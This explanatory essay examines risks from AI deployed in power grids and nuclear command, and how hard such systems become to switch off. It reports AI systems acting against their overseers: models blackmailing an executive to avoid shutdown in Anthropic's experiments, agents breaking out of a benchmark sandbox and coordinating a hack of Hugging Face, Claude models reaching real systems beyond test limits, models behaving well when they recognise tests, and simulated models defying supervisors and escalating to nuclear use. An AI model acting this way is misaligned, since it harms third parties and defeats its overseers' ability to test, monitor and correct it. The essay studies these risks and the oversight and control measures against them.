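The argument depends most on the second and fourth premises. If tests could reliably identify influence-seeking systems, operators would not install them. If society could always recover, a system that turned on it would end up with nothing, and the fifth premise would fail.

The fourth premise is very hard to satisfy, because recovery would have to fail almost everywhere. In late 2026 this still seems a long way off, because AI in essential services is mostly used to forecast and advise.

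A weaker version of the argument doesn't require a point past which recovery is impossible. Christiano's influence-seeking systems hold back to preserve their future influence, but a system with a short-term goal may have no such reason to wait. If a dispatch AI aims only to minimise this summer's costs, the threat of removal in the autumn won't deter it from cutting reserves. It could cause a national emergency from which the country fully recovers. This version still requires a hidden wrong objective and real authority over the grid, but not patience or a plan to take power.

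### The blackmail experiments of June 2025

Anthropic ran the most widely discussed experiments on whether models would choose harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the company tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

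Critics reasonably called the scenario contrived. The emails put the threat and the means of blackmail close together, and the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. The experiments show that models can choose to harm someone who obstructs them, but the 96% rate does not indicate how often they would do so in real use. The experiments also did not test whether a model would wait for a better moment, because the scenario supplied both the motive and the deadline.

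In a version of the experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This makes the criticism harder to interpret, because an unrealistic scenario could make a model look safer than it is. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, though, since the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random.

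### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

A year later, AI agents coordinated a real attack. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of them accidentally impossible. Agents broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

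The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work tracing back to this coordinator. The agents developed signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another, though some efforts still broke down into conflict. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during one stage of the attack quickly joined in, while recognising in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

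The agents carried out the attack only to pass the benchmark and learn how its automatic scorer worked. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) distinguishes their choice to attack from their ability to do so. The ability was no surprise, since earlier tests and expert assessments had suggested that such models could mount an attack like this.

The incident weakens one part of Ngo's objection. A common goal and a general tendency to help their peers were enough for the agents to coordinate without binding commitments. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Copies of one model in different utilities might likewise share a goal without negotiating one.

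Another part of the objection fits the evidence well. The agents had very little to lose. Many had impossible tasks, and those recruiting others for risky experiments often looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. A system with a large, secure role might be harder to recruit.

The agents acted as soon as they found a way, rather than waiting for a moment of weakness. Their activity fell sharply when many runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. An AI in a control room might run for years, giving it more time to coordinate and staff more time to notice.

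People can be slow to notice what AI agents are doing. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents carried out the attack. Cotra called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents, Defense One reports. If activity on this scale can stay hidden for weeks in a leading AI company's own test, a water utility would probably find it harder to work out what its agents were doing.

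### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Anthropic's models have also caused harm outside the company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This suggests such events are rare, although the models may have had no opportunity to do comparable harm in many of those transcripts.

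These four cases show that a model may do things it would otherwise avoid if it mistakes a real situation for a test, as a dispatch AI might if it mistook an emergency for an exercise. The opposite danger is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

The rate was higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%) of one hacking challenge, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The 21% rate therefore describes a model told to hack without its normal restrictions, and is not an estimate for a model that schedules power stations.

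Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Improved training would be good news for an operator, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the results would be weak evidence of how they behave in deployment.

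Suppose an operator thinks a model is 10% likely to be misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned model passes every test, while a misaligned one passes only when it recognises the test.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises a test | Chance that a model is misaligned after passing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the operator learns almost nothing from the test. Ten tests would lower the figure to 3.7% if the model had to recognise each one separately, but it would stay at 9.1% if the same clue gave all ten away. The tests would then share a flaw, as backup systems can.

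Testing can miss hidden behaviour, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much it misses. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. The incidents have at least served as the kind of warning Christiano hoped for, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

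### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

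METR examined that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

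The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. A critical finding deserves some extra weight when the company could have blocked it, though a reviewer who knows about the veto may still soften the wording.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The company considers undetected, severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". A model that behaved well until a crisis would be a case of context-dependent misalignment. The report acknowledges that some forms of this second kind may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

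Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own. But it rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from customers' use, compared with "likely" for most reversible threats inside the company. Anthropic can monitor its own agents closely, whereas a customer such as a grid operator has to rely partly on its own staff to notice trouble.

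Reassurance based on AI models' limited capabilities may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the length would grow about tenfold. These are mostly software tasks, so success at them does not directly show that a model could cause a blackout, but it is relevant to whether an agent could carry out a long plan without help. The same researchers find that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell when models' limits no longer provide reassurance.

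METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, the automation of AI research. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A finding about the models of July 2026 also does not cover the many later models that a utility with a ten-year contract will receive as updates.

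## How military AI could turn an error into escalation

An AI's mistake in a military crisis can lead to escalation, an increase in how violent or widespread a conflict is, because an adversary has to guess whether the mistake was deliberate. If the adversary wrongly decides that it was, it may respond with force and give the first side a real reason to do the same. The equipment on a power grid, by contrast, reacts to a dispatch AI's mistake according to its settings and the laws of physics. Escalation between nuclear-armed countries could also kill far more people than a blackout.

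### One false warning, step by step

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are in a naval standoff. A wildfire breaks out near one of B's missile bases, and A's infrared satellites detect three hot spots. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If A detects an attack, it plans to launch its own missiles before B's can destroy them, a policy called launch on warning. Allowing for the time needed to detect an attack and carry out the orders, A has perhaps ten minutes for the steps in this table.

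| Step | What the AI does | What a person can check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Labels the hot spots as missile launches | Whether another kind of sensor, such as radar, also detects missiles | 2 minutes |
| Analysis | Combines the launches with reports that B moved troops yesterday, and concludes that B is attacking | Whether the reports come from independent sources | 3 minutes |
| Recommendation | Ranks three military responses | Whether the list omits a better option, such as phoning B | 3 minutes |
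| Response | Drafts the orders | Whether A can still call its forces back | 2 minutes |

The times are invented. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's early AI programmes, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may leave leaders "mere minutes" to decide, while in other situations they may have days or weeks.

A person takes part at every step, but each person sees only what the previous step produced. The analyst sees three launches rather than three hot spots, and the leader sees an attack with three possible responses. Radar may not help at first, because it cannot detect a distant missile until the missile rises above the horizon.

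The warning can also seem to grow stronger without new evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour of the standoff is 1 in 100,000. The satellites always detect a real attack, and they give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours. After one alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%. If a second, equally reliable and independent sensor also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91%. But if the second report comes from an AI that has only read the first sensor's output, the chance stays at about 1%. A leader who doesn't know that the second report is based on the first could overestimate the chance of an attack about ninetyfold.

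In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have used far more than five. If an AI had persuasively presented the same data as a small strike on the Soviet leadership, the low number of missiles might not have seemed suspicious.

Ordinary error is enough to cause all of this, but misalignment could make the recommendation step worse. If A's developers had trained the AI on exercises that scored it by how few enemy launchers survived, it might rank an early strike first no matter how doubtful the warning was.

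### When the adversary's AI reacts

Suppose A's leader chooses the mildest response and sends bombers into the air so that B cannot destroy them on the ground. B knows it has launched nothing, so the takeoff seems unprovoked. B's AI classifies it as preparation for an attack, and B readies its missiles. A's AI then treats B's preparations as confirmation of the original warning.

Speed makes such an exchange dangerous mainly when the two sides tend to overreact. Suppose the two leaders need 30 minutes to get on a call, and each military move is 10% larger than the one before. If each side takes 15 minutes to react, they make two more moves before the call, and the last is 1.2 times the size of the first. If AI cuts the reaction time to one minute, they make 30 more moves, and the last is about 17 times the size of the first. But if each move is 10% smaller than the one before, the last of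 those 30 moves is about 4% of the size of the first.

Slower reactions or faster communication between rivals would help. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop command systems from taking AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. A country that installed these alone might fear that its rival would strike first, so they would be easier to accept if both sides had them. The United States and China have made some progress on communication. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

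### Why military use is harder to make safe

Military warning systems face deliberate deception as well as the accidental sensor failures that utilities face. Shanahan expects attackers to use faked recordings of leaders and disinformation tailored to distort the signs that warn of an attack. A warning AI that handles random errors well may still fail against an adversary who has studied it.

No one has fought a nuclear war that could supply training data, so developers have to use exercises and simulations, in which the enemy may behave more predictably than a frightened government would. A system could look competent in these simulations and then fail in a real crisis, just as the obstacle-course agent looked competent until someone moved the coin.

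Secrecy means fewer people can look for flaws. A developer may not see how its model behaves on a top-secret network, and an army is unlikely to publish a detailed account of a failure the way CrowdStrike did. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to explain to an adversary. If one country tells another that its own software mistook a wildfire for missiles, the other country cannot inspect the software to check.

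Some military tasks also require behaviour that would be a warning sign elsewhere. A company can treat deception by its customer-service AI as a fault, but an AI that plans naval operations may have to mislead the enemy about a ship's location. Its overseers must make sure it doesn't also mislead its own commanders. Training it never to deceive or plan harm would make it useless for the job.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

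Patriot is an air defence system whose software classifies objects in the sky and can recommend or carry out attacks on them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. As at Dhahran in 1991, misalignment was not the cause, so these cases are evidence about how people supervise automation.

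The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system had operated largely automatically in the 2003 Iraq war. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky during that war was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very low error rate could result in a death.

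Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy radar and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. The exchange stopped there because the pilot and the Patriot crew were on the same side, but Countries A and B would have no shared commander to stop them.

### Language models in war games

In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) told five language models to act as military or foreign policy decision-makers in simulations that included an invasion and a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now long out of date.

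Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a much longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

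| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. The first column counts any choice at or above the tactical level, so it may include some players that only threatened a strategic strike.

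Press coverage of the study used 95% for two different results. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats and other signals. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

The game also included accidents. The software had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this happened. Players reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing options that scored 725 and 950. Accidents were therefore most destructive when a player had already escalated so far that one more step meant all-out war.

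Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 lost every match to both rivals and reached the tactical level in only 17% of cases. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its matches. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from it were wrong. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that it would hold back. However, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the other details.

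No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. If models advising militaries behaved like this, each move in the exchange between A and B would tend to be larger than the last, and speed would make the escalation worse.

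### What war games can predict

Payne's earlier experiment, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), had almost the opposite result. Models facing three geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. The two experiments used different models and different tasks. The earlier task was a set of separate decisions, while the later one was a long contest with a winner and a loser, which may have encouraged the models to play to win.

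Small changes in how a question is presented can also affect whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and using them guaranteed victory with no chance of retaliation, so a model's decision to launch may simply reflect a correct reading of the rules.

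A model in a game also acts as the national leader, while a deployed one would probably summarise reports or draft options for someone else. The model in the game may detect that the crisis is fictional, as models sometimes detect safety tests. And it is hard to tell whether its choices are unusually aggressive without comparing them with people's. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made this comparison and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

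The percentages in Payne's table are therefore poor estimates of what a deployed system would do. The games provide stronger evidence that a model's behaviour can change sharply with the situation. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it almost too cautious, but a real warning of nuclear attack always comes with a deadline.

Escalating in a game is also different from disobeying orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations in which models deceived people without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. This behavior also occurred only in simulation, but it is closer to misalignment than anything in Payne's table.

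### Whether human approval is a real check

The most common safeguard is to require a person to approve what the AI recommends. Critics say this can become a formality. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure could choose from a list of AI-generated options that leaves out more creative ones. Kimball and Shanahan both point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

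This can happen even to a careful officer. Suppose 10 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are bad. The officer catches five of them but also rejects 2% of the sound ones, or about 20. The officer's superiors see that about four in five rejections were wrong and may well urge more trust in the AI, although the five correct rejections could have prevented a disaster.

The counterargument is that AI can also give people better information and more time. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. These systems are already partly automated. In the case of A and B, an AI that compared the hot spots with weather data and maps of active fires could have identified the false alarm within seconds. The Tornado case also supports this argument, because a little more time would probably have saved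 the aircraft.

If AI cuts the analysis from three minutes to one, the leader gains two minutes to think, unless A's planners use those minutes to launch sooner. Shanahan expects the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, to outweigh the benefits. There is no good data to settle this, but using AI to rank responses is riskier than using it to check a warning against independent evidence, because checking corrects errors and ranking mostly passes them on. Moving away from plans that require prompt retaliation, as Kimball recommends, would give the leader more time with or without AI.

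### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. In the United States, that authority belongs to the president. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it, including facilities, equipment, procedures and people. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems. US doctrine divides command and control into five functions, and AI could be used in each without having any authority to launch.

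| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Deploying and maintaining the weapons and the people who operate them | Predicting when equipment will need repair |
| Planning | Preparing and changing plans for nuclear use | Drafting and comparing plans |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Detecting launches and combining intelligence |
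| Decision-making | Reviewing whether to use nuclear weapons and consulting on it | Summarising evidence and ranking options |
| Force direction | Carrying out the decision | Protecting the communications network from attack |

The false warning passed through situation monitoring and decision-making, where an AI can affect the outcome without controlling a weapon. There would usually be more time to correct a mistake in force management. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance, and also proposes using it to strengthen human oversight.

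AI outside these systems can also influence a nuclear decision. A general-purpose model might write an intelligence summary that later informs a nuclear briefing, and the president might not know that AI was involved. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) argues that the most serious risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe, not from AI with direct authority over the weapons. This indirect influence becomes more likely as language models spread through the Pentagon's ordinary work.

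Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command. In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But his article quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, as planning to use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, though work continues on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

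A country might even want to reduce human control, because its threat to retaliate may seem more credible if an enemy believes that a machine will act automatically and nobody can lose their nerve. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. But if the system mistook a wildfire for an attack, the same automation would leave nobody to stop the response.

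### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The page lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (restated in May 2026) |
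| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| Russia | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement (2026) |
| India | Nuclear decisions to remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

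The American, British and French promises go further because they also cover the information that leaders receive. But a state might be able to keep such a promise just by having a person read and forward an AI's summary. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop". In the wildfire case, A could keep its promise at every step and still act on a false warning.

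Attempts to make human control a common rule have not won over the nuclear-armed states. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. According to the UN record, six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Several governments that support human control in their own statements therefore did not support the resolution. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

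The newest commitment came from a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks cover military action in general and do not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement's scope depends largely on what counts as "major". Sending bombers into the air as a precaution might not qualify, though in the case of A and B that move made B ready its missiles.

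## Why embedded AI becomes hard to switch off

Keeping a person in charge of an AI helps only if that person can stop it without causing unacceptable harm. Dependence is the harm that would follow if an operator withdrew an AI and nothing equivalent replaced it in time. It can grow for years without anyone deciding that it should.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose a grid operator hands dispatch to an AI and leaves its old control room intact. Switching the AI off is fairly easy in the first week, because the dispatchers can go back to their desks, but it gets harder with time.

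Some dispatchers leave, and the rest lose practice. An operator with a working AI has little reason to replace those who retire, and any new hires learn to supervise the AI rather than do the dispatching themselves.

Manual equipment also disappears. Local control panels and dedicated phone lines to power stations cost money to maintain, and a manager can easily justify removing a panel that nobody has touched in three years. Refresher training might restore a skill within weeks, but ordering and installing new panels could take much longer.

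Other software comes to rely on an embedded model. Maintenance-planning software and a tool that bids in the electricity market, for example, might both be built to read output in that model's format. Scientific American reports that Pentagon staff have to detach Anthropic's Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it handles classified data. One interviewee said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Staff also adapt to a model. Each model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who have spent months learning to spot them have to start again with its successor.

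Demand can grow to fill the capacity that the AI creates. If better dispatch lets the same lines carry 10% more power, data centres and factories may move in and use it. If the AI were then switched off, dispatchers would have to take over a grid that nobody has ever run by hand. Even if they remembered their training well, they might have to disconnect customers to keep the grid stable.

A second model could take over from a suspect one, but only if someone has already tested it on the same equipment and kept it up to date. If the second model is a copy of the first, the operator has to switch off both.

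Much of this is reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate authority may still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But a grid operator has to pay for a replacement every year, and it earns nothing until the AI fails.

### How much skill professionals lose

The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen but still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of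 the 648 patients they examined without the AI, a rate about a fifth lower.

The study was observational, so a heavier workload or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. It also can't distinguish lost ability from lost attention. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's highlight may recover within days of losing it, but one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma would need retraining.

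Older research on autopilots suggests that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If dispatchers are similar, they may remember how to disconnect a line long after they stop being good at judging which line to disconnect.

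People who start work after the AI arrives may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but the experiment covered only one short session, and the developers who had AI help might catch up if they used the library every day.

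### When switching off pays

The rule from the opening example is that an operator should switch off an AI when *p*, the probability that it is misaligned, exceeds *W/H*. Dependence raises *W*, the harm from withdrawal.

*H*, the loss that withdrawal prevents, includes only damage that has not happened yet. Suppose *W* is $40 billion and *H* is $100 billion. If the operator waits for better evidence and half the damage happens in the meantime, *H* falls to $50 billion and the threshold for switching off the AI rises from 40% to 80%. Waiting can therefore make an operator more certain that the AI is misaligned and still weaken the case for switching it off.

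The threshold rises only if *W* grows by a larger proportion than *H*, and more use of AI doesn't guarantee that. These invented figures show four cases:

| Situation | *W* ($ billion) | *H* ($ billion) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the AI takes over | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| The AI gains authority, and staff stay in practice | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| The AI spreads to three more regions like the first | 4 | 400 | 1% |
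| Authority stays the same, but skills and manual equipment go | 40 | 100 | 40% |

The last row overstates the effect. If a misaligned AI stays in charge, the operator will probably have to withdraw it eventually, and will then pay for the withdrawal as well as the damage. If the damage alone is $100 billion, adding the $40 billion cost of withdrawal raises *H* in the last row to $140 billion and lowers the threshold to 29%. When *H* includes the cost of withdrawal, the threshold reaches 50% only if withdrawal costs as much as the damage, and it never reaches 100%.

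Nobody seems to have tracked both *W* and *H* for one service over several years, so whether *W* outgrows *H* in practice is a matter of judgement. *W* probably would outgrow *H* for the grid. *H* jumps when the AI starts sending instructions, because the AI can then black out the region, and it can't do much worse later. *W* starts low and climbs for years as the grid loses its dispatchers and their equipment. The threshold is therefore lowest just after the handover, when the operator has seen little of the AI's behaviour, and rises as evidence accumulates.

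If an army keeps giving its AI more authority, *H* could grow as fast as *W* or faster. Commanders would then need less evidence to justify switching the AI off, but they would also have more to lose if they didn't.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense withdrew a frontier model from its systems, including some that it was using in a war. It did so because of a contract dispute, and nobody had found that the model was misaligned.

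US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

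The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. A senior official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The official also said that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement".

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either treat Claude as a danger and label the company a supply-chain risk, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without the restrictions.

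Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but Hegseth allowed six months for the handover, as reported in Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

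The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war against Iran despite a federal ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). In June the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*).

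On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that Maven had moved months earlier. He did not say what it was 90% of. Vincent reports that Michael also called it a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He presumably meant on classified systems, since the unclassified GenAI.mil portal had offered Google's Gemini since December.

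The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. It missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article that relays BBC reporting. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said on 11 October that the replacement had not affected operations. According to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as successors, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

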